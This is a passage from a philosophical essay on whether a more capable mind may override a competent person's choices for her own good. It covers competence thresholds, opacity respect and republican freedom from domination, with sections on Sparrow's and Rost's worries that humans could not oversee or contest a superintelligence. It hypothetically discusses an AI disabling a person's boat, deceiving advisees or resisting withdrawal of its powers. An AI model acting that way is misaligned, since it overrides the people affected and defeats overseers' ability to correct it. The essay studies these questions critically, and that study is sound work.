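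It is much less clear what determines the threshold. Choosing the level that would do people the most good overall would make the constraint depend on welfare. One could instead consult intuitions about cases, but these come from a world in which humans override other humans, often mistakenly or selfishly, so they may already include a large allowance for error and abuse. A threshold that suits neighbours and officials might be too high for a reliable mind. Nozick's point about higher beings applies here too, since people cannot tell from the cases they know whether the allowance would still be needed.

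Any exact figure would also seem arbitrary. If T were 50, the mind could stop Ana for a gain of 51 but not for a gain of 49. Defenders can reply that a vague boundary is still a boundary, as with night and day, and that the mooring line and the voyage are on different sides of it. This is fair, but it gives little guidance about the serious cases in between, where a very capable mind would most often want to act.

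### How paternalism could wrong someone it benefits

Several philosophers explain the constraint by asking what paternalism does to a person besides affecting their welfare. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes an influential definition by Seana Shiffrin. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, in a matter that is legitimately the other's to control, because they regard their own as superior. The paternalist need not use force, or even aim at the other person's welfare. A more capable mind that ran Ana's affairs because it considered its own judgement better would fit this definition.

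Groll develops the idea with an example. Fatima wants to go to a loud concert, but her doctors have warned her that she may go deaf if she doesn't wear earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her, which violates her property rights. Now suppose she could get there only by taking Rob's car, and he hides his own keys instead. She has no claim to his car, yet Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her if he is acting only, or overridingly, for her good. Groll proposes that competent people have an exclusive right to act in that way for their own good, and that anyone else needs their authorisation to do so.

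Groll thinks this doesn't rule out ordinary kindness, such as giving birthday presents, because people usually have implicit permission for it. Couples give each other a good deal of freedom to look after one another, and students who join a class let the professor make them write drafts. Ana has given the mind no such permission, so on Groll's account it would wrong her by disabling her boat. It would also wrong her by refusing to lend her one of its own boats if its only reason was her safety. Some readers will find that too broad, since Rob seems entitled to keep his keys for almost any reason.

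Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalists wrong people by intruding on their ability to choose and act for reasons. He divides this ability into three powers:

- recognition, which is seeing that something might be worth pursuing at all;
- discrimination, which is choosing among the things one recognises as worth pursuing; and
- satisfaction, which is carrying out what one has chosen.

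In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult son not to drink. She could keep him from finding out what people like about alcohol, which would interfere with recognition. She could exaggerate the dangers, which would interfere with discrimination. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could help him stick to that by hiding a friend's invitation to a bar, which would interfere only with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks that keeping him ignorant is the most objectionable as paternalism, because it shapes everything he might go on to choose, and that hiding the invitation is the least. Paternalists therefore need a larger benefit to justify interfering with the more basic powers, and should interfere with the least basic one that will achieve their aim.

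A more capable mind might prefer the opposite order. Instead of disabling Ana's boat, it could have arranged her life so that she never heard of anyone sailing alone across an ocean. She would then have felt no frustration, and a mind that counted only her experiences would think this a kinder way to keep her safe. Cholbi's account gives a reason to think it is worse. However, his ranking compares only how paternalistic acts are, and only when they share a goal. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes, even if the lie is more paternalistic. The account also suggests that a threshold should vary with the kind of interference, but it does not specify any thresholds.

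### Whether the wrong remains when the mind really does judge better

On one account, paternalism is wrong because it insults people by treating their judgement as inferior. Groll held a similar view in 2012, but by 2018 he had largely given it up in response to critics. This account would be a weak basis for constraining a more capable mind. A chess grandmaster doesn't insult a beginner by expecting to win, and a mind could wish Ana well and correctly believe that it judged better than she did without contempt for her.

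Cholbi treats the insult as a result of the intrusion. He argues that people should defer even to judgement they have good reason to mistrust, because respecting someone's agency means treating it as a boundary. The power to choose includes the power to choose badly, so someone who respected only faultless choices would not be respecting that power. He borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which holds that once people have a certain minimum of ability, others should refuse to treat them differently because of how much more they have, even when the differences are easy to see.

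Cholbi compares this to a judge who sets aside hearsay or evidence obtained by coercion. The hearsay comparison doesn't help Ana much, because courts distrust hearsay partly because it is unreliable, and the mind's evidence about her is very reliable. Coerced confessions are a better comparison. A judge can have reason to exclude one even if it is true, because of what the police did to the suspect to get it. But this assumes that the suspect has a claim against such treatment, and the dispute is about whether Ana has a similar claim against the mind.

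Groll's right supplies such a claim directly. If the decision is Ana's because it concerns her own good and she is competent to make it, it remains hers even when someone else would make it better. Cholbi reports that Groll, in his 2012 paper, described a competent person's will as "structurally decisive", meaning that it takes precedence over considerations such as the person's welfare. The same is true of Feinberg's nations, since a country does not lose its sovereignty when a better-governed one appears next door.

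On the accounts that begin with intrusion or authority, then, the mind wrongs Ana even when its judgement is better. But Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can justify paternalism despite the wrong, and Groll says the right he describes need not be absolute. A mind that judged very well would find more occasions when the benefit was large enough, and would be mistaken about them less often. It could therefore be justified in overriding people more often than any human would be, though it would wrong them each time. These accounts protect only competent people, and it would take a separate argument to show whether the arrival of such a mind could change who counts as competent.

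### Whether equal consideration leaves room for a constraint

Someone who accepts equal consideration of interests can also accept a constraint against overriding people's choices for their own good, since the principle does not permit every means of serving people's interests. To be consistent, a mind that declines to force a gain of 20 on Ana should also decline to force the same gain on anyone else, including a mind like itself. A strict maximiser will find the constraint harder to accept, because it sometimes requires the mind to leave Ana worse off when nobody else benefits.

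The difficulty would disappear if leaving competent people alone always did them the most good. Feinberg notes that this would have let Mill keep both his utilitarianism and his absolute ban on paternalism, but that Mill could not show it was true. Defenders of a constraint therefore have to justify it another way, and what they give up depends on the justification they choose.

Some philosophers, probably most famously Joseph Raz, hold that people have rights because some of their interests are important enough to put others under duties. Ana's interest in directing her own life could support such a right without any duty to maximise. This approach fits equal consideration particularly well. If the same interest would protect a more capable mind from interference, that mind can't deny Ana the protection merely because she is less intelligent. It would therefore have to abandon the split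 view.

Basing the right on a person's interest in making her own decisions means giving up the absolute ban. When an intrusion barely affects that interest and would save the person from something terrible, the interest may no longer be strong enough to support the duty not to intrude, as Arneson's examples suggest. The account also has to be supplemented to handle the case of Ana's brother. If Ana's interest in making her own decisions is the whole basis of her right, the mind can point out that five times as much of that interest is at stake if it does nothing.

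A maximiser can adopt the constraint as a rule, without changing their basic theory, because people do better under it. Utilitarian rules of this kind might also explain Mill's firmness. But Ana then has only as much protection as the evidence about error and abuse supports, and she could lose it if people found a way to verify that a mind was reliable. The rule also has to be good for people who choose badly, and they might reasonably ask to be exempt from it.

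The constraint might instead be a separate principle that the mind accepts alongside equal consideration. Feinberg takes this approach, and Groll suggests that one might defend it by appealing to people's capacity to set their own ends. It gives Ana the most protection, because it applies to an infallible mind as much as to a foolish neighbour and forbids overriding her once even to stop her brother from overriding her five times. If the principle gives way when the stakes are high enough, it can also allow the mind to hold her mooring line.

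Anyone who takes this approach has to give up welfarism, because they must sometimes accept a worse life for Ana out of respect for something other than anyone's well-being. They also need a separate account of whom the principle covers, since the importance of an interest no longer settles that, and Nozick offers only a conjecture. A mind could consistently accept equal consideration and reject the separate principle, so people could not argue it out of paternalism by appealing to consistency alone. They could follow Feinberg and ask whether it recognised the principle in its attitude towards its own life, for instance by asking how it would react if a still more capable mind began making its decisions.

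## Competence thresholds and whether enhanced minds could raise them

Feinberg, Groll and Cholbi all protect Ana's decision only if she is competent to make it. The competence threshold is the level of decision-making ability at which a person gains full authority over their own affairs, and below it others may decide for them. A mind that wanted to stop Ana could therefore accept their views about competent people and argue that she isn't competent. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that people with enhanced intelligence could one day say the same of everyone else, on grounds that most of us already accept.

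### Wikler's argument

In 1979 Wikler published a paper on paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disability. Such a person may know perfectly well what they want and still find that others can stop them from signing a contract or managing their own money. If the justification is simply that other people are more intelligent, then very gifted people should have the same power over everybody else, which hardly anyone believes. Wikler returned to the problem thirty years later in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, which imagines a society where the gifted are the majority. The argument runs roughly as follows:

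1. Society may restrict the liberty of incompetent adults for their own good.
2. Adults are incompetent when their abilities fall too far short of what the tasks of adult life demand.
3. How much those tasks demand depends partly on how a society arranges them.
4. An enhanced majority could arrange them to suit its own abilities, and unenhanced people would then fall short.
5. So an enhanced majority could justifiably restrict unenhanced people for their own good.

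The second step explains why gifted people have no special power over others today. Renting a flat or opening a bank account takes a certain amount of intelligence, and having more than that helps little. The third step explains how a person can be competent in one place and not in another. Someone with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm but, with the same abilities, get into serious trouble in New York.

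Suppose an enhanced majority rewrote the rules for pensions, mortgages and medical consent in terms that its members could absorb in a minute but an ordinary adult could not master in a month. Unenhanced people would keep losing their savings, and the majority could sincerely propose to manage their money for them.

Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable could infer that society already restricts too many people. This has some merit, since many adults with intellectual disabilities vote, marry and hold jobs when they have the right support. But few people would give up the first step altogether, because that would let someone with severe dementia sign away their house. Anyone who accepts the first step and rejects the conclusion has to find a relevant difference between Ana's position and that of the person with dementia.

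### Three standards of competence

Whether there is a difference depends on what we measure competence against. Suppose, for illustration, that a single scale captured decision-making ability. Ana scores 100, the most capable human scores 140, and anyone who scores 70 or more currently counts as competent. Now suppose enhanced people arrive who score 400.

On a relative standard, a person is competent if they are not too far behind the most able. If the cut-off is half the top score, it rises from 70 to 200 when the top score rises from 140 to 400, and Ana loses authority over her life although nothing about her has changed. This standard captures part of what makes paternalism tempting, since there is little point in taking a decision away from someone if nobody else would make it better. But it is unstable. The enhanced people would lose their own authority as soon as a mind arrived that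 scored 1,000, and Ana would regain hers if the abler minds disappeared. There is also no reason to prefer a cut-off of half the top score to one of nine-tenths, which would have put Ana under the control of gifted people all along. This is close to Singer's imaginary society, which ranks its members by intelligence test.

Wikler's argument relies on a different standard, on which competence is the ability to cope with the tasks a society sets. Ana is competent as long as those tasks still require 70, however clever her neighbours are, but not if the neighbours redesign them to require 150. This standard fits how we think about gifted people, and it connects competence with harm, because people who can't cope with important tasks tend to get hurt. It puts ordinary adults at risk of being judged incompetent, but mainly in the areas of life that have become harder. The arrival of enhanced people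 doesn't make the sea more dangerous, so Ana is as competent to decide about her voyage as she was before. Wikler's argument therefore threatens her control over her pension much more than her control over which risks to take with her body, whom to live with, or what to believe.

A third possibility is to fix the threshold at a particular ability, such as understanding reasons and acting on them. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, comes close to this. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate their choice. An unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. Ana would pass this test no matter how capable other minds became.

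The reason to favor an ability standard is that a person needs certain abilities for a decision to be their own. A man too delirious to understand that a bridge is unsafe has not decided to risk crossing it, so there is no such decision to respect. Ana has weighed the dangers and decided to go. Her decision is still her own, even if a mind that reasons better might have decided differently. Mill's cut-off, the capacity to improve through discussion, is also an ability standard.

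However, an ability standard protects people less than it appears to. If the test is whether someone understands the information relevant to a particular decision, no ordinary adult will pass it for a sufficiently complicated contract, and the verdict will be the same as on the task standard. Feinberg's test of voluntariness becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, so an enhanced mind could similarly argue that no human being understands enough to make the decisions with the highest stakes.

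A defender can answer by limiting what counts as relevant. Patients can validly consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, as long as they know roughly what will happen to them, what could go wrong and how likely that is. Similarly, Ana knows that a storm could sink her boat and that rescue might not come, so she doesn't need to understand the mind's model of the atmosphere. This answer works well for decisions whose main consequences people can grasp, but not for a financial product whose possible outcomes nobody could explain to her even in outline.

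### The liberal reply

In 2023, the philosopher Michael Gentzel defended unenhanced people against Wikler by appealing to classical liberalism, the political tradition that puts individual liberty first. In Gentzel's view, classical liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not permit enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability. Ana is competent, so on this view an enhanced person may not restrict her liberties for her own good, even if the gap in ability between them is as great as the gap between Ana and someone with severe dementia, or greater.

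This reply rightly rejects the relative standard outright. It is less decisive against Wikler's own version of the argument, because Wikler can agree that competent people should be free and still claim that unenhanced people would no longer be competent. Classical liberals wrote for societies in which most adults had broadly similar abilities, so they seldom had to say whether the competence threshold would rise if the tasks of life became much harder. A liberal who wants to keep the threshold fixed needs an argument for an ability standard, such as the one about whose decision it is.

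Gentzel also suggests that classical liberalism could help protect disenfranchised groups if enhancement makes existing inequalities worse. This is a reason to keep the threshold fixed, and even a welfarist could accept it, since those who would raise the threshold would gain power by doing so. But this argument does not show that unenhanced people could cope with whatever institutions enhanced people built.

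### Institutions too complex for ordinary people

Much therefore depends on whether an enhanced majority may make life so complicated in the first place. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) lists this as one way some people's enhancement might harm others. Adults of normal ability usually think they are entitled to set up democratic institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand and that legally exclude children. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right to replace our institutions with theirs, even if we could not participate effectively in the new ones. As Douglas puts it, their existence would make ordinary people liable to a harm that it was previously wrong to inflict on them.

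The philosopher Allen Buchanan has discussed the same danger. It can arise even if everyone agrees that unenhanced people matter as much as anyone else, just as children can't vote even though people don't think they matter less.

Equal consideration requires the majority to count what the excluded people lose, but the majority's gains can still outweigh those losses. Suppose there are nine enhanced people for every unenhanced one. Compared with a simple set of institutions, a complex set would make each enhanced person 2 units better off and each unenhanced person 15 units worse off. Among every ten people, the gains total 18 and the losses 15, so a maximiser would choose the complex institutions.

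The majority may have better options, though, such as keeping a simple route through its institutions, with plain summaries, safe default contracts and advisers who answer to the person they advise. If this lowered each enhanced person's gain by 0.5 and reduced each unenhanced person's loss to 3, the net gain for every ten people would rise from 3 to 10.5. An enhanced majority should be unusually good at designing such a route. If it made unenhanced people's lives unmanageable without trying to provide one, then restricted them because they couldn't manage, it could hardly claim to have given their interests equal weight.

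Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, asks how a liberal state should respond if enhancement divides its population. In the scenario, a decent state has free elections and broad civil liberties, and safe, beneficial genetic enhancements are available to everybody. But many citizens distrust the authorities and refuse the enhancements, often because they resist or avoid the evidence. Over the generations, the enhanced become healthier, cleverer and richer, while those who refuse sink towards the bottom of society.

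Bognar thinks enhanced and unenhanced people could keep the same civil and political rights. People already differ greatly in health without differing in their rights, and differences in intelligence needn't matter either, provided that everyone can take part in social and political life. Wikler's argument casts doubt on that condition, because if politics became too complex for unenhanced citizens to follow, they could have an equal right to vote but be unable to use it effectively.

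The state might also treat the refusal as evidence of incompetence. Bognar rejects this as impermissibly paternalistic and likely to lead quickly to coercion. People who resist evidence may be irrational, but they do the resisting themselves, so their choices don't seem less autonomous. This answer also covers Ana's decision to reject the mind's advice, but it doesn't cover people who accept all the evidence and can't keep up. The fact that they could have had the enhancements doesn't help, since being responsible for a weakness doesn't make it more acceptable for others to run your life. In many cases, their parents would have refused on their behalf.

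The division may not be sharp, either. Bognar expects that people might choose different bundles of enhancements, with most somewhere in the middle, and that the range would widen as new technologies appeared. Under a task standard, the threshold could then rise gradually with the average. Each small increase in complexity would leave a few more people unable to cope, with no obvious point at which to object.

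A state might try to keep people from falling below a raised competence threshold by limiting enhancement. Bognar points out that this would favour citizens who think genome editing is wrong over those who don't, which a liberal state is supposed to avoid. The state could also enhance people against their will so that they met the new threshold, but a decent state does not force unwanted medical treatment on its citizens.

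### Range properties and opacity respect

Someone who wants a fixed threshold has to explain why people above it should have equal authority when their abilities differ so much. One explanation uses Rawls's idea of a range property. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre. Similarly, all adults above the threshold equally count as competent, even though some reason much better than others. On Rawls's view, equality can rest on being within the range, and variation within it needn't affect anyone's claims.

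A critic might object that if ability gives people authority, it seems arbitrary to ignore how much of it they have. On Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which Cholbi borrowed, we should ignore it because respecting people's dignity means treating them as opaque, without looking into how far above the minimum they are. Carter's *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) adds that we construct people's moral or political status, and that we ought to make it depend on the range property and not directly on the varying abilities underneath. We can do this without denying that those abilities vary.

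Elections already work somewhat like this. A polling clerk in a small town may know which of her neighbours have studied the candidates' programmes and which have never read a newspaper, but she gives each of them one ballot paper. She can do this without pretending that they are equally well informed, because acting on the difference is not part of her job.

Opacity respect alone does not rule out every form of paternalism. The mind could say that it had assessed only the voyage, not Ana's ability, and would have stopped an equally capable mind from making the same mistake. In practice, overriding a considered decision usually involves ranking one's own judgement above the other person's. But a maximiser that would override anyone making the same mistake shows no special disrespect for Ana's abilities. Ruling out its intervention requires a right to decide, of the kind that Feinberg and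 Groll defend. Opacity respect can then explain why people of very different abilities should have that right equally.

Its critics also object that it rules out too much, since people assess one another's abilities all the time, such as when they hire a plumber or decide which friend should drive home. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds by distinguishing two versions of the view. On the "state only" version, opacity respect applies only between the state and its citizens. On the "twofold" version, individuals also owe it to one another, but only regarding the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also avoid assessing some less basic capacities.

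These versions would give a more capable mind different duties. If only states owe people opacity respect, an AI system owned by a private company might owe Ana none, even if it influenced as many lives as a government does. On the twofold version, the mind could presumably judge her seamanship, as a sailing instructor would, but it could not grade her basic capacity to run her life and use the grade against her. If it came to govern people, it would have the stricter duties of a state.

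### A mind that cannot help seeing

Humans can often show opacity respect by not asking how competent someone is. A more capable mind might notice every gap in Ana's reasoning within minutes of meeting her, as an adult notices that a child has miscounted. Such a mind could never respect her if respect required not knowing about those gaps.

The example of the polling clerk suggests that it doesn't require ignorance. She knows things about her neighbours that she disregards, and the mind could do the same with its estimate of Ana's ability. It might do so more reliably, since the clerk can show her opinion of a neighbour without noticing. The mind could also legitimately use some of what it knew. To explain the risks of the voyage in a way Ana could follow, it would need a fairly accurate idea of what she already understood.

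But part of the appeal of opacity is not being seen through, and the mind's promise not to act on what it knows doesn't fully restore that. The mind is perhaps like someone who can hear the neighbours through a thin wall. They aren't to blame for hearing, but they can still choose not to listen more closely, keep records or repeat what they hear. Ana might reasonably feel exposed even if the mind behaved perfectly. That would be a drawback of living alongside such a mind, and overriding her choices wouldn't reduce it.

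Changing how someone thinks is more intrusive than observing it. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, draws on Carter's idea to argue that the state violates requirements of respect when it forces offenders to undergo brain interventions. If it is wrong to do this even to offenders, it is hard to see how a more capable mind could be entitled to correct Ana's attitude to danger without her agreement, when she has wronged nobody.

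### Why the line should sit where it does

The idea of a range property shows how people can be equal within a range, but not which range to use. Scoring above 70 and scoring above 200 are both range properties, so enhanced people could treat one another as opaque equals while managing the lives of everyone who scores lower. Carter's claim that we construct people's status makes this problem more pressing, because a society of enhanced people could construct that status differently.

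The best reason for keeping the competence threshold low is that people who cross it become able to connect what they do with reasons for doing it, which gives others a settled decision to respect. Further ability makes people's decisions better but not more truly their own. Someone who proposed a new threshold at 200 would have to identify a similar change at that level, not just list mistakes that people make below it.

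Any line will treat some people differently even though they are nearly the same. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, raises this objection to absolute moral rules in general. If torture is never permissible, then an act that only just counts as torture is forbidden even to prevent a catastrophe, while an act that is very slightly less bad might be allowed. Likewise, if the line is 70, a person who scores 69 may lose control of their money while a person who scores 71 keeps it. Deciding case by case, and restricting only the decisions a person can't make, reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. But this problem doesn't support a higher line, since people just below a line of 200 could make the same complaint as people just below 70.

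Practical considerations also favour a low threshold. If it is 70, most of the people who judge where it lies are subject to the same rules as the people they judge. Only enhanced people would be qualified to test anyone if the threshold were 200, and nobody they classified as incompetent could check the result. A welfarist might therefore prefer the low threshold even without accepting that it marks a difference in kind.

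### Supra-persons and a second threshold

Some philosophers think there could be beings who differ from us in kind, as we differ from animals. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Common-sense morality currently recognizes one threshold. On this view, people may sacrifice animals, which are below the threshold, for fairly minor benefits, while human beings are above it from birth onwards and have equal protection against being sacrificed for others. If supra-persons came to exist, there might be a second threshold, with stronger protection for everyone above it.

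McMahan illustrates this with numbers. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. If supra-persons also had much longer lives and a much greater capacity for well-being, it might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 950 supra-persons, or even 900. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it would save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

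Buchanan denies that enhancement would have this effect. If people became better at practical reasoning or at holding one another accountable, the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being", with the same moral status as before. People already differ widely in these capacities, and we don't conclude that some have a higher status than others. This is essentially the argument from range properties, applied to moral status.

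McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about capacities we already have. But self-consciousness and acting for reasons seem to have emerged when evolution combined and improved simpler capacities found in animals, and further enhancement might produce something equally new. Supra-persons might have free will in a strong sense that many people believe humans have, though many philosophers disagree. Or they might directly experience others' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the view that the only important threshold is the one just below us "too congenial to be true".

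That suspicion is reasonable, but even if a second threshold exists, it does not justify paternalism. McMahan's numbers concern when one individual may be sacrificed to benefit others. When the mind stops Ana for her own good, nobody else benefits. Someone could accept that she may be killed to save 900 supra-persons and still hold that none of them may interfere with her boat for her own good.

Common-sense morality gives a two-year-old as much protection as an adult against being killed for their organs, but very little authority over their own life. The threshold for protection against sacrifice is therefore much lower than the threshold for running one's own affairs, and a change in one would not automatically change the other. A supra-person who wanted to manage Ana's life would need a separate argument that authority over one's own life requires the new capacity.

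Strong free will wouldn't justify a higher competence threshold, even if supra-persons had it and human beings didn't. Supra-persons might claim that Ana's choices had never really been hers, so there was nothing for them to respect. But if human beings lack this kind of freedom, they have always lacked it, and the competence threshold has still tracked a difference between a woman who weighs the risks of a voyage and a man too delirious to understand a warning. That difference would remain if beings with greater freedom arrived.

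Supra-persons who could experience other people's mental states would have a different advantage. They could feel how much the voyage means to Ana, which would remove one of Mill's main reasons for thinking that she knows her own good best. But being better informed about her would not answer Estlund's question about what makes them boss.

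## Freedom from domination by a benevolent power

Suppose the mind thinks Ana's voyage unwise but lets her go. She crosses the ocean as planned, so the objections to overriding her choice don't apply. But she could sail only because the mind allowed it, and it could have changed its view and disabled her boat at any time. Some political philosophers think this was enough to make her unfree.

These philosophers call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic and not any modern party. Philip Pettit is the most influential of them today. On their view, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in that person's choices at will. Living under such a power is domination, even if its holder never uses it.

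### The kind master

Republicans often begin with a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. If freedom were the absence of interference, this slave would have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry points out that, on this view, a slave would also become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this hard to believe, because the slave still needs his master's permission for everything he does. Ana could likewise avoid interference by planning only voyages that the mind was likely to approve, but this would not make her freer.

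The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference, held that every option in a free choice must be an open door. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut it.

Pettit counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading someone about it as interference. So a mind with no control over Ana's boat could still dominate her if it was free to deceive her about the weather. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) adds that the dominating party must know it has this power but the dominated person need not, so Ana could be unfree without ever having heard of the mind.

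Pettit objects most to such power when it extends to basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as what to say, where to go and what work to do. People need enough security in these choices, though not perfect security, to pass what he calls the eyeball test. This means they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

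Slaves would prefer a kind master to a cruel one, but republican political theorists want the master to have less power over them. Making an AI system care about people would make it a kinder master without reducing its power over them.

### Two tests for a more capable mind

Laws interfere with people too, so republicans need to explain why a good state does not dominate its citizens. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit's test was whether something forces those in power to track people's interests as the people themselves judge them. His later test, in *On the People's Terms*, is whether the people subject to a power control it, so a state does not dominate its citizens insofar as they share equally in controlling those in power. The encyclopedia entry treats the change as a clarification, not a new view, but the two tests can give different results for a more capable mind.

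A mind that reliably serves Ana's welfare, as the mind judges it, fails both tests, because it follows its own view of her interests and she has no control over it. It would fail even if its view were always correct.

Suppose instead that the mind defers to Ana's view of her interests out of kindness. It still fails the 1997 test, because nothing forces it to defer. It would arguably pass if its designers made it unable to do anything but defer, because it then could not stop the voyage, which Ana thinks is good for her. But it would fail the later test, because the designers would have decided how it behaved and Ana would have no way to change that. To pass the later test, the mind would have to be accountable to the people under its power, and they would need an effective way to contest its decisions.

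Frank Lovett, another republican, offers a standard that a mind could meet more easily. He thinks power is not arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. A mind that could override people only in cases listed in a published law might meet this standard. But if the law told it to stop every dangerous voyage, Ana still couldn't sail. The encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary community where well-known rules govern every detail of life, so nobody has arbitrary power, but people have little choice. Most people wouldn't want to live there, so freedom from domination can't be the only kind of freedom they care about.

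### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would be a bad outcome even if they were kind owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument roughly as follows, using "superintelligence" for an AI far more intelligent than any human:

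1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Pettit likewise calls paternalism "an exemplar of domination" because paternalists put their own interpretation of people's interests in place of those people's own.

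Sparrow thinks it also wouldn't be enough for the machine to ask people what they wanted and listen to their reasons. A government has to justify its decisions to its citizens, but they must also be able to stop it when its reasons don't convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen only out of goodwill.

Sparrow also argues that people could not pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence, because they would not be its equals. They would have reason to please it, as pets please the people who feed them. But Pettit's test allows large inequalities, as long as they don't give anyone the power to dominate others. Ana can look a brilliant navigator in the eye, and she could do the same with a more capable mind that could not control what she did. Sparrow's conclusion depends on the assumption that superior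 intelligence would bring superior power.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine built so that it will never want to harm us. He thinks it would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be an agent. Luck finds the doubt about agency unconvincing, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

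A guarantee against harm would not protect Ana's choice. A machine that could never act against her welfare could still disable her boat if staying ashore was better for her. To prevent this, the machine would also have to be designed so that it could not override her.

If the machine were not an agent, its makers might be the ones with power over the person it overrides. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, and that government by algorithm might reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can transmit its creators' will. On Pettit's account, a more capable mind would probably be an agent anyway, because he counts any system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its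 representations of them, whether or not it is conscious.

### Power that comes from superior ability

Hamilton applies Pettit's account to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser, or targeted advertisements might spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid interference. Hamilton thinks users need what Pettit calls "antipower", the means to hold those with power over them to account. Providing it is difficult because technology companies operate across borders and innovate faster than states can regulate them, but it is at least clear whom states should regulate.

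Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that reforming institutions might not work against a much more capable mind. Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has a limited constitutional role and tries to carry out its mandate. Human institutions can legally suspend or dissolve the system, and they must periodically renew its authority. Formally, this arrangement is close to what republicans ask for.

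Existing checks work because the people responsible for them can judge what they are checking. Legislators, with help from economists, can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target and change its mandate if they are dissatisfied. They could not assess a superintelligence in the same way, and a legal power to override it would be worthless if they couldn't use it in practice. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but Rost argues that this prescription "loses its target" when the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination.

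Several safeguards might also fail at once. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. But if overseers could not understand a superintelligence, they would be unable to follow its explanations, evaluate its performance or tell which decisions to contest. Rost thinks philosophers need a new theory of what it means to contest a decision in these circumstances.

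One might object that principles taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn such a system. Rost replies that the same principles give mixed results for existing institutions, and largely favourable ones for the accountability of central banks. The principles are therefore not biased against every unelected authority, though they may still be biased towards authorities that humans can understand.

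Rost is right that better rules would be useless against a mind that could get around any rule. But a gap in ability leads to domination only if the mind has some way of interfering, such as disabling boats or freezing bank accounts. People can deny it some of these means without understanding its reasoning. Ana doesn't have to follow its argument about the weather to keep it off her boat's computer. Denying it the power to deceive is harder, because any mind that advises people could also mislead them, and they often couldn't tell.

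Pettit's recent paper suggests how people might control something better at planning than they are. He distinguishes groups that can make new plans from teams that only carry out existing ones, such as lifeguards with a drill for each kind of emergency. He thinks citizens can restrain a government as a team, by voting, protesting and going to court. They might likewise have a standing procedure for withdrawing a more capable mind's powers. The procedure would need to work even if the mind foresaw it and wanted to keep its powers.

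Rost also suggests that several superintelligent systems could check one another. This might prevent any one of them from doing as it liked with Ana. But if she had no control over them as a group, the group would dominate her instead.

### The probability of interference

Some defenders of freedom as non-interference, including Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who developed the idea of opacity respect, think republicans misdescribe the kind master. According to Moen, these defenders hold that people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them, and that someone's mere power to interfere does not make them unfree.

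They can still explain why a slave with a kind master lacks freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* entry, which Carter co-wrote, describes two ways. One is to look at combinations of actions. If a slave can go for a walk only after flattering his master, he is not free both to walk and to refuse to flatter. The other is to consider the likelihood of interference, which is usually higher for people under someone's arbitrary power.

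Suppose Ana could live under a mind with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping her voyage, or in a democracy with a 1 in 20 chance of banning solo crossings. If only the probability of interference matters, she has more freedom to sail if she lives under the mind. For Pettit, only the mind dominates her, provided that she has an equal share in controlling the democratic government.

Republicans have struggled to say what matters besides the probability of interference. If Ana is free only when interference is impossible, nobody is free, since a stranger could always stab her in the street. Some republicans therefore require only that nobody be able to interfere with impunity, but they must then say how often attackers must face prosecution.

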